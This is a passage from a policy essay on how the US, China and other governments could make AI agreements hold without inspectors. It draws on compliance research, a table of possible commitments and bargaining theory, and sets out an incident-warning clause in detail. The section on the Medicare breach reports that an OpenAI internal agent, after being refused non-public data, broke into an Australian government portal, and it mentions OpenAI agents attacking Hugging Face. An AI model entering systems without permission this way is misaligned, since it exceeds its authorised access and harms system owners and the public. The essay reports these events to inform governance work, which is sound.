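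The political scientist Beth Simmons collected yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of observations, compared with 76 per cent for the others. Much of the gap reflects other differences between the two groups. After allowing for the differences she could measure, Simmons concluded in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions. She argued that governments sign to reassure markets that doubt them, and that breaking the commitment would then damage their reputation.

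von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data and came to a different conclusion. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If mostly sick people take it, doctors learn little by comparing their health with that of everyone else. Countries choose whether to sign in much the same way, and the Fund encourages them to do so once they have removed their restrictions.

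The timing supports von Stein's argument. In roughly the four years before signature, the share of countries that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent. Countries in those four years were 18 per cent less likely to restrict payments than other non-signatories, and their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. Von Stein then used a statistical method meant to account for causes that can't be observed directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and concluded that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

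Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection is a problem, but argued that a treaty can attract willing governments and still constrain them afterwards. They also objected that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the unobserved causes are distributed. In their own analysis, selection explained little of the difference between von Stein's results and Simmons's results from 2000.

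The reply is right that evidence of selection doesn't rule out constraint. A government may remove its restrictions because it wants to sign, and then keep them off during a crisis because it has signed. But because restrictions fall before signature, a simple comparison of governments that signed with those that didn't is unreliable, and the rest of the dispute depends on statistical assumptions that are hard to test. Article VIII is also an easier case than most promises about AI. It is legally binding, and the Fund consults its members every year, so a government can't easily hide a breach. Even a large effect of signing Article VIII would not show that a government keeps a political commitment it can break in secret.

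### Reputation, law and routine

Simmons's explanation relies on reputation. Other governments may be less willing to make agreements with one known for breaking its word. Suppose a government loses *r* this way in every period after exposure. The largest temptation it will resist rises from *δpc/(1 − δ)* to *δp(c + r)/(1 − δ)*. If *c* and *r* are both 10 and *δ* is 0.9, a government with a 5 per cent chance of exposure will resist a temptation of 9, rather than 4.5. That is still less than the agreement is worth in a single period. Because the loss of reputation follows only from exposure, reputation multiplies the effect of detection but can't replace it, and it helps most with promises whose breach others would notice anyway. The evidence that it works is also uncertain. Article VIII is one of the clearest cases, because the Fund itself punishes nobody, but if von Stein is right, reputation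 had little effect on compliance there once governments had signed.

Domestic law can enforce an international promise even when no foreign government is watching. If a parliament writes the promise into a statute, companies have to obey it and courts can hear complaints. The European Union is the strongest example. Downs and colleagues describe how Community law became part of member states' domestic law, and how governments gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish breaches as integration deepened. This is evidence about law backed by a powerful court, and agreements on AI have no similar court.

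An agreement can also help people at home campaign for their government to comply. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, international institutions are likely to produce compliance this way only under narrow conditions: supporters of compliance must be strong enough to defeat those who benefit from the status quo, but not so strong that they would have won without the institution. The post leaves open how often this happens. Downs points out that a government may police its own industry less strictly when it sees foreign competitors breaking the rules without consequences.

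Bureaucratic routine is the third support. The inequality assumes that a government keeps recalculating whether to comply, but Chayes and Chayes argue that officials don't have time for this, so they follow the existing rule until something important changes. Officials who oppose a treaty usually argue about what it means, because anyone who proposes to violate it outright has to persuade colleagues who take compliance for granted. The negotiations help to build this routine. Before the talks on a convention to protect the ozone layer, the State Department had to clear the American position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the environmental and space agencies, the budget office and several others.

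The evidence here is mostly theory and description. Chayes and Chayes present routine as a reason to expect compliance in general, but say it doesn't guarantee compliance in any particular case. Routine can also work against a promise, since an official who finds the promise inconvenient may carry it out half-heartedly without anyone having decided to break it. Routine probably helps most when an agreement gives particular officials regular work, such as filing a monthly form. An oral understanding between two leaders may leave their officials with no text to follow.

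## What can be required without inspectors

In the compliance inequality, a government's gain from secretly breaking a promise and the chance that others will notice both depend heavily on what the promise covers. Negotiators can rarely change either one for a given activity, but they can choose which activities to include in an agreement. Without inspectors, the promises most likely to hold are those that few governments would want to break and those where violations would be easy to see.

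### What outsiders can see

A government can use satellite images to locate a rival's large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists other ways to find AI chips, including supply-chain records, spying, public sources, electricity use and whistleblowers. It also lists reporting duties and surprise inspections, which would need the rival's consent. A count of the chips gives an upper limit on how much computation a country could use for training.

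Released models are easier to study, especially open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models. Neither needed the other country's permission. But as Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in The Wire China, people with little money and varying expertise can modify open models to make them more harmful. A test of the published version may miss what modified versions can do.

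Outsiders can test a closed model only if the developer lets them use it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. By July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

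Leaks and whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't, but no government can count on having them. Most proposals to protect whistleblowers also concern reports to their own government, which are of little use to a foreign rival. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, would let employees report risks to "appropriate government offices" without fear of retaliation. If a Chinese engineer told Beijing about a secret training run under such a rule, that wouldn't help Washington, and an engineer who told Washington directly may be imprisoned as a spy.

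Outsiders can't see a company's unreleased models, how it trains them, or what it uses them for internally. Even in a developer's own country, outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether its safety and security claims are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal from researchers at more than two dozen organisations. The auditors it recommends would need "deep, secure access to non-public information", including how companies use their models internally and how they make decisions about safety. A foreign government could get this information only by stealing it.

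### Eight possible promises

The clauses in this table are examples, not quotations from any agreement. Visibility means what others could notice without help from the party that made the promise.

| Commitment | Clause | Temptation | Visibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | "Each party will warn the other within 24 hours of learning of an AI incident that affects it." | Moderate: silence avoids embarrassment and protects secrets | Partial: the victim may find the breach itself | Worth requiring, if the definition is good |
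| Exchange of testing methods | "The parties' technical agencies will share methods for testing models for cyber and biological risks." | Low for basic tests, higher for the best ones | High for what arrives, none for what a party holds back | Easy to keep, but shallow |
| Published risk frameworks | "Each party will require its frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit severe risks." | Low for publishing, moderate for following the document | Full for the document, little for the practice | Worth requiring, though the practice needs auditors |
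| Human control of nuclear and major military decisions | "A human will make every decision to use nuclear weapons or begin a major military operation." | Very low for nuclear weapons, higher where speed matters | Almost none | Likely to hold for nuclear weapons, doubtful elsewhere |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | "No party will allow the release of a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons." | Moderate: releases bring sales and influence | High for public releases, low for theft and private sales | Worth requiring for public releases |
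| Securing model weights | "Each party will require developers to protect frontier model weights to an agreed standard." | Low: mostly the expense | Low until a theft comes to light | Likely to hold where governments want security anyway |
| Limits on training computation | "No party will allow a training run above 10²⁴ operations." | High | Partial for chips, very low for what they compute | Needs verification |
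| A pause in automated AI research | "No party will allow developers to use AI systems to carry out AI research." | Very high: a secret lead may last | Almost none | Needs verification, and the methods are immature |

Exchanging testing methods is attractive because each side can see what it receives. But neither can see what the other has kept back, and governments may keep back a lot. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House said it would keep the framework secret. Officials who won't show their criteria to the American public are unlikely to show them to Beijing. De Mooy suggests a compromise borrowed from export controls, in which the government publishes the thresholds that trigger a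 review and keeps its assessment methods classified. Governments could then easily exchange the published thresholds.

Anyone can check online that a company has published a risk framework, but publication doesn't show whether the company follows it. American developers have promised the White House to hire external auditors to examine their internal controls, but each company can choose its own auditor, according to Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Cato regards this arrangement as a strength because it avoids government licensing, though a rival government would probably find it less reassuring.

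Outsiders can hardly check the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because they can't tell from a launch whether a person or a computer ordered it. The promise may hold anyway, because few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. Governments are more tempted to remove human control in conventional war, where a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. A government could also claim to have kept its promise while giving a person only four seconds to approve a decision.

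Breaches of a restriction on dangerous releases are easy to see, but the parties may not agree on what counts as one. Almost all of China's models are open, and its developers use openness to spread them abroad. The US government also encourages open models. A clause against releasing dangerous models would therefore restrict something both governments want, and it would affect China more. A party would most likely evade the clause by arguing in public that its model isn't dangerous enough to be covered.

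Most governments already want their developers to protect model weights, so a shared security standard requires little beyond money and effort. A promise not to steal the other side's weights would be far less likely to hold, because the thief gets a working model and the victim may never find out. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. This is his opinion, but an informed observer's uncertainty is evidence that outsiders can't easily detect such thefts.

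How easily outsiders could detect a breach of a training limit depends on how high the limit is. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier example would reach that limit in about seven hours. A cluster of 1,000 such chips, small enough for an ordinary commercial building, would reach it in about 29 days but would need about 79 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. Outsiders could therefore rule out a breach of a limit of 10²⁷ if they were confident that a country had no large clusters. The lower limit would change more, but ruling out a breach of it would mean finding every small cluster too.

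A pause in automated AI research would be harder still to observe, because a company could breach it by running software on computers it already owns. The temptation to cheat is also growing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI is already speeding up its own development. A government that secretly used AI this way during a pause could gain a permanent lead.

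The US government might also struggle to impose such a pause at home. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts seldom permit. A rule about how companies use AI agents might be more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule about what researchers may publish.

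With domestic reporting, each government could at least learn what its own companies are doing. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that American developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research, and report material changes within four business days. The Chinese government would not see these reports, but without something like them, even the US government would not know whether its companies were observing a pause.

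### The Medicare breach

Wording makes more difference for incident warnings because they fall in the middle of the table on both temptation and visibility. Germany and Singapore were among the countries that called for incident reporting at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. A breach in Australia a few months earlier is a good test of how a warning clause would work.

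On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

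OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The team found it while going back over billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, a review that began after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. At 2.42am Canberra time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for public tip-offs. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message the following afternoon. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

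The news took 84 days to reach Canberra. The breach appeared in OpenAI's internal records after 55 days, and the email came 29 days later. A warning clause could have shortened those 29 days, and the nine it took the news to reach the Prime Minister's office, but it could have done little about the first 55.

### A warning clause in full

Suppose that the United States and Australia had agreed to something like this:

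> Each party will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operated from its territory has entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission. Each party will require developers to report such events to it within 72 hours of discovering them. Each party will name an office, open at all hours, to receive notices and confirm receipt within two hours. A first notice will give what is known about the time of the event, the systems affected and whether the activity is continuing. The recipient will use the information only to protect people and systems. Every three months, each party will report how many such events it knows of, even if there were none.

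The trigger is what the AI system did, rather than how much harm it caused. A trigger based on harm would probably have missed the Medicare breach, which the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called minor. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness, because its definition of a "serious incident" can exclude a cyber incident that causes no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to address this with guidelines that cover "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", but that wording seems to be more about attacks on a model than attacks a model carries out.

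A trigger based on conduct will produce more notices. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cyber incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That many notices would have to go to an office, because a hotline between leaders couldn't handle them. The parties would then need a faster route for anything that looks like the start of an attack.

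The agreement would also have to address deliberate hacking. No intelligence service will report its own operations, so a clause requiring it to would be broken almost immediately. The duty to report should therefore cover only unintended intrusions. A government whose agent is caught during a deliberate operation could still send a late notice and call it an accident, so late notices should count for less than early ones, particularly when they arrive just after the victim has started asking questions.

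The rule needs separate time limits for the company and its government because they learn of an incident at different times. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report such incidents, so OpenAI could have stayed silent while the US government complied with a 24-hour rule. If the company's 72 hours had started on 12 August, a notice would have reached Canberra by 16 August, 25 days before the email did. The company's limit should start when it discovers the breach, because it cannot report what it has not yet found. Governments could shorten the delay before discovery only by requiring developers to search their agents' logs regularly, which would cost more. OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for such incidents.

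Australia has yet to settle its own reporting deadline. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but the one on reporting only asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out. That is weaker than the headline on the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Prime Minister Albanese said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would require companies to notify the government properly, but how soon they would have to do so remained unclear.

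An Australian law could require companies to warn the Australian government directly. This may work better than a message through two governments when the countries are allies, but would probably work less well between rivals. An American company may hesitate to tell the Chinese military that one of the company's AI agents has entered a Chinese military network, and may need the US government's permission. The channel between governments matters most in such cases, because the victim could easily mistake an accident for an attack. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed a similar danger between the American and Soviet navies.

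A named contact point is the easiest part of the clause to provide, and in the Medicare case it might have saved more than a week. OpenAI reasonably wrote to the agency that ran the portal, but nobody was watching the inbox it used. If the clause had required confirmation within two hours, OpenAI would have known by then that nobody had read the message. Access to senior people did not make up for the lack of a working contact point. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but the government heard nothing formally until the email arrived.

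The first notice should be short, because waiting for a complete account was one reason for the delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". The email was quite good, because it described how the model got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing. A notice like this can be useful without disclosing the model's weights, training methods or full capabilities. A government that had to disclose those would have a much stronger reason not to report an incident.

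Limits on how the recipient can use the information further reduce the temptation to hide an accident. A government will hesitate to report one if the other side can respond with sanctions or treat the report as a confession. Australia plans a similar rule for companies, which can expect some protection from penalties if they report in time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

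Confidentiality is harder to promise. A government that answers to a parliament can promise to delay publication and protect technical details, but it can't credibly promise to keep an incident secret forever. In November, at a senator's request, an Australian minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the breach. Some showed officials had worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

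### How silence would come to light

An unreported incident may surface because the victim finds it, an employee talks, the company confesses later, or another victim of the same agent goes public. None of these is certain. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

The quarterly report in the clause is meant to make hiding an incident riskier, because an official would have to sign a false number every three months. Without the report, a government that hides an incident has only failed to send a message, and can blame a backlog. The report also becomes a routine task for an official, who will presumably start chasing companies for answers before each deadline.

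The parties could also estimate how many incidents go unreported, with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose that in one year Australia finds 20 intrusions by American agents on its own, and 12 of them were also reported to it. The reporting rate is then about 60 per cent. If Australia received 30 reports altogether, the true number of intrusions is about 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50, of which about 12 were neither reported nor found by Australia.

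The estimate assumes that the intrusions Australia finds are no more likely than others to be reported. But a government will more readily report intrusions it expects the victim to notice, so the true reporting rate is probably lower. The method also doesn't work for a country that finds no intrusions itself. Still, if the estimated rate fell from 60 per cent to 20, the country receiving the reports would have good reason to ask why, even without inspectors. A country can also check other governments' honesty better by improving the monitoring of its own networks.

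### Four proposals

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose that specialists from the US and Chinese governments meet regularly to share how they test models and reduce risks, starting with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The two governments would not bargain, so neither would act only because the other had agreed to. Export controls, China's open-model strategy and access to American models would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander reject two more ambitious ideas as premature. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with defined red lines.

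The Brookings proposal would be easy to sustain because it contains no promise that a government could gain by breaking. It might even change what developers do, if one side learned of a danger it had missed and acted on it for its own reasons. But it offers no way to obtain restraint that a government wouldn't choose alone, which is where an agreement could add the most. MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest a commitment to make contact between meetings when something urgent happens. This is a small incident-warning clause, and it would raise the same questions about triggers and deadlines.

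Loke and Casper propose starting with open-weight models, because researchers anywhere can check them against a standard without special equipment or much trust. They suggest a working group of technical and policy experts that could develop shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps, later, red lines for closed ones. However, the check comes after release, when nobody can recall the weights, so a breach would be obvious but could not be undone. Open models have also trailed the best closed ones by a few months, so an agreement covering only open models would leave out the most capable systems.

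The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about restraint. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain development in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Of these, only reporting is possible without giving somebody access to the developer, and an auditor with that access does much the same job as an inspector. The model could still work without foreign inspectors if each country audited its own companies and shared the results, but each would have to trust the other's auditors.

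Whether mutual restraint needs checking depends on what each government thinks would happen if it cheated and won. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and a catastrophe that destroys it at −1,000. Cheating is then attractive unless the government puts the chance of catastrophe above about 9 per cent. Two governments that both put the chance at 30 per cent would not want to cheat, and would only need to convince each other of that. If one of them put it at 2 per cent, the other would have good reason to want inspectors.

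Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the danger is much higher than 9 per cent, but they don't assume that governments agree. Their draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would have been illegal under this limit because it took roughly four times as much computation as the upper threshold. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

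Because the parties don't trust each other, the coalition would verify compliance by locating existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring how their owners use them. Interviews and whistleblowers would help expose forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, so they include a staged version that would build up to the full halt from present conditions.

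## How bargaining and deadlines shape the text

Nobody had to negotiate the warning clause for the United States and Australia. If two rival governments wanted one like it, ministries on both sides would ask for changes before anyone signed. The duty to notify might go through four versions:

1. "Each party will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operated from its territory has entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission."
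2. "Each party will promptly notify the other of any serious AI incident that affects it."
3. "The parties intend to notify each other, as appropriate and in accordance with national law, of serious AI incidents."
4. "The parties recognise the importance of timely communication about AI incidents, and each will name a contact point."

The second version might come out of consultations at home. Lawyers who fear missing the time limit have changed "within 24 hours" to "promptly", and an intelligence service that doesn't want to report its own operations has replaced a fairly clear trigger with the word "serious". In the third version, "as appropriate" lets each government judge when to give notice, so it can stay silent without breaking the promise. "In accordance with national law" lets a government cite a secrecy statute, including one it passes later. The fourth version has no duty to notify,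 and its main verb is much like the one the Paris Call uses about incident classification. The contact point survives because it is almost no burden and both sides want it.

The UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021 published its drafts, so outsiders could see how bargaining changed the text. The first draft called on countries to speed up "the phasing-out of coal and subsidies for fossil fuels". Two days later, the draft covered only "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that don't capture their emissions, and only "inefficient" subsidies, which it did not define. In the closing session, India asked for a "phasedown" of coal instead of a phase-out, and the other countries reluctantly agreed. The final text still went further on coal than the conferences' earlier decisions, none of which had mentioned it.

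India could insist because the conference works by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. Similarly, in December 2002 a single member kept the World Trade Organization from meeting its deadline for a decision on medicines for countries that can't make their own. Governments can go ahead without an objector, or threaten to. In the 1980s, when British objections stalled talks on the European single market, France and Germany threatened to create a free trade area between themselves. But the threat works only against a country that the others can do without, and an agreement on frontier AI that left out the United States or China would miss many of the leading developers.

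Negotiators can also secure a clause by making a concession on another subject. That may rescue a deal, but it gives each side a reason to hide how much it wants one. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand a political concession in return. American officials would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a nuclear agreement. Similarly, the more Washington stresses the importance of its hotline with Beijing, the more resolve China can show by not answering it. Governments could use an AI incident channel as leverage in the same way.

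### Why lasting deals take longer

Governments argue over some texts for years and settle others in days. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains part of the difference with a two-stage model. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then each decides whether to keep it. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one, so each waits for the other to give in, and both go without the benefits of cooperation while they wait.

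Let *s* be how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal than from the other one, when the yearly benefit to be divided is 1. Let *k₁* and *k₂* be what a year without a deal costs each state, and *r* the yearly rate at which both discount the future. If they don't settle at once, the expected wait in years is

*s / (r × (1 + k₁ + k₂ − s)).*

Fearon gives an example in which *s* is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate, *r*, is 10 per cent. The expected wait is one year, with a 63 per cent chance that one side gives in sooner. The wait falls to about ten weeks if the discount rate is 50 per cent and rises to five years if it is 2 per cent. At each rate, this is the longest average delay the model allows.

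Patient states wait longer for better terms because they expect to benefit from those terms for decades, and because another year of waiting matters less to them. So although patience makes promises easier to keep, as discussed earlier, it can also stop governments from agreeing on what to promise.

How long the deal is expected to last has a similar effect. Central banks that want to prop up a currency settle quickly, because the benefit will be gone if they spend months arguing over who buys how much. A border may last for generations, so governments have more reason to hold out. Russia and Japan have accepted poor relations for decades rather than give way over the Kuril Islands.

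If neither side expects the other to keep any deal, neither has reason to bargain hard over the terms, because a state can concede every point and then ignore the text. Fearon expects governments in this position to discuss how to make monitoring possible, to issue vague commitments for political purposes, or not to negotiate at all.

His main historical evidence is the early Cold War. American officials said arms control was unenforceable without inspections, but some had another reason to wait. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States a bargaining advantage that it should not give up for little in return. Dulles seems to have expected better terms later, which is how a patient state behaves in the model.

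One memo can't establish the general rule, and Fearon presents his cases as a preliminary assessment. He has no good way to measure how much leaders discount the future. His model allows only two deals, and if states can offer compromises, it is unclear in theory whether patience causes delay. Some talks take a long time simply because the subject is complicated or a government needs time to win support at home.

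### Agreements that are easy to leave

Any government can drop a political commitment at any time. If Fearon is right, its negotiators therefore have little reason to hold out for better terms and are likely to sign quickly. A fast agreement on AI is thus poor evidence that the parties have overcome their differences.

Agreeing quickly isn't proof of bad faith. Central banks also reach the currency agreement quickly, and they may keep it for the few weeks it matters, but that agreement specifies what each bank must do. If governments quickly agree on a text that gives nobody a task, they have probably avoided their disagreements rather than settled them.

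An easy exit, such as a line saying "this rule lapses after two years", can help negotiators keep a clause precise. A government that would never accept a permanent 24-hour warning rule might accept a two-year trial, after which both sides would know how many notices had arrived and how many had been late. The drawback is a weaker incentive to comply, since being caught matters less when the agreement is about to end anyway. That is tolerable for incident warnings, but it would be much riskier for a limit on training, where a party could cheat near the end and keep the model.

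Governments sometimes fight over wording that binds nobody. One explanation is that the wording may be reused after the promise has lapsed. Fearon suggests that repeated negotiations create precedents, which later negotiators treat as the natural place to settle. A government that lets a phrase into one summit declaration can expect to see it in the next draft, where removing it will look like a change of policy.

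### Political upheaval as an opening

A government also has to decide whether its rival is worth negotiating with. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in the rival country can make a deal more likely, because it makes other governments less sure of what they thought they knew. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why there are so few, and why some have intrusive monitoring while others rely on self-reporting.

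In her account, the effect of upheaval on agreements depends on what the governments believed beforehand. Friendly states that trusted each other may have restrained themselves without a written agreement. When one of them becomes less predictable, the others hedge by asking for a formal text with some light exchange of information. Adversaries start out confident that the other side would cheat, so they sign nothing. If upheaval raises the chance that the other side is sincere, a deal may become worth the risk, but only with heavy monitoring.

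Suppose a government gains 10 from a deal if its rival is sincere and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Monitoring lowers the government's payoff by 2, but it catches cheating early and so reduces the loss from cheating to 4.

| Chance that the rival is sincere | Value without monitoring | Value with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −17 | −4.6 |
| 50 per cent | −5 | 1 |
| 75 per cent | 2.5 | 4.5 |
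| 90 per cent | 7 | 6.6 |

A government that is only 10 per cent confident wants no deal, with or without monitoring. At 50 per cent it wants a deal, but only with monitoring. At 75 per cent it still wants some checks, and at 90 per cent it would rather have a deal without monitoring and save the expense.

Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 midterm elections. The two sides signed the treaty in December. Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably helped produce it, though the less intrusive inspections may have helped too. Upheaval is also far more common than arms control,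 and most changes of leadership produce no agreement.

The argument implies that Washington and Beijing, if they expect each other to cheat, will accept real limits on military AI capabilities only with intrusive monitoring, and the methods for monitoring AI are immature. Their light agreements so far don't contradict this, because exchanging views or naming a contact point doesn't limit either side's capabilities. But an election or a change of leadership could create an opening for a deal that closes before anyone has built the equipment to monitor it. That is a further reason to fund verification research now, even if the rival currently refuses to discuss it.

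### What a deadline does

Negotiators often settle at the last moment. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) studied this in the laboratory. Pairs of strangers bargained by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize. Pairs who had not agreed after around ten minutes got no tickets. Many of the agreements came in the last few seconds. Changing the prizes or what the players knew affected the terms of the agreements more than their timing. Similarly, in one sample of American court cases, 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before the trial, and 13 per cent on the day itself.

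A tighter deadline can lead to fewer agreements. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students took a quiz and then bargained in pairs over how to divide a salary budget. The better performer in each pair had a claim to more, and pairs that failed to agree got nothing from the budget. With ten minutes to bargain, 4.5 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 31.4 per cent with 90 seconds and 38.1 per cent with 45 seconds. Even the most hurried pairs had time for several offers, so slow typing doesn't explain the failures. Time pressure raised the failure rate most when the two first proposals were far apart. The pairs that did agree reached similar terms whatever the time limit.

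*Optimal Deadlines for Agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2009) models two players who must choose between two options and don't know whether they really disagree or only seem to. In this model, a deadline helps only if the chance of real disagreement is neither too high nor too low.

The parties also have to believe that the deadline will hold. *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* attributes last-minute agreements to optimism, because a party that expects its bargaining power to grow will wait. In the model, the last-minute rush disappears if the deadline is uncertain and the parties can make offers very frequently. Trade negotiators know that they can extend a date they chose themselves, and Fearon finds that such dates have been largely useless for getting final offers. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the US president's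 negotiating authority from Congress ran out. His administration had not asked for an extension, so the other governments believed the date. In the later Uruguay Round, the law allowed a two-year extension, and the negotiators let the original date pass.

A more important difference is that governments at a summit can hold a signing ceremony for an agreement that leaves their dispute unresolved. The students in the experiments could only divide the money or lose it.

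### Moscow and Copenhagen

President Nixon arrived in Moscow on 22 May 1972 to sign the SALT I agreements, which were still unfinished. The two delegations had been negotiating for two and a half years and were still working in Helsinki, while Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, bargained with Soviet leaders in Moscow. On 26 May the two sides settled the last dispute, about how to count submarine-launched missiles, and the leaders signed late that night.

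Both leaders took the deadline seriously, and it led to concessions but not to an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile. The five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons nevertheless banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The United States defined "heavy" in a unilateral statement, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced. Many Americans felt cheated, but the agreed text did not forbid the deployment.

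The limit on the size of missile silos was almost as awkward. The parties had agreed not to increase their dimensions "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent. They did not say whether a silo could become both deeper and wider. Making a silo 15 per cent deeper adds 15 per cent to its volume, but making it 15 per cent deeper and 15 per cent wider adds 52 per cent.

More time might not have produced a definition, since the Soviet Union planned bigger missiles and had good reason to avoid one. The summit determined which disputes the leaders had to resolve that week. They had to agree on numbers before announcing limits on submarine missiles, but they could announce a ban on new heavy launchers without agreeing on what "heavy" meant. The ABM Treaty, which they signed the same night to limit defences against missiles, had no expiry date and twice as many articles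 as the Interim Agreement. This fits Fearon's argument that governments take more care over terms they expect to last, though missile defences may also have been easier to define.

Governments had given themselves two years to reach a new climate deal at the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, and more than 100 leaders came for the end. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short text, which allowed them to announce an agreement with much less in it than earlier drafts. The final Copenhagen Accord left out the goal of halving the world's emissions by 2050 and the date for concluding a binding treaty. It recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, and had two blank tables in which countries could enter their own targets by the end of January.

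At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, rich countries promised developing ones close to $30 billion over three years and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. But several countries objected to the text, which a few leaders had written without them, so the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it.

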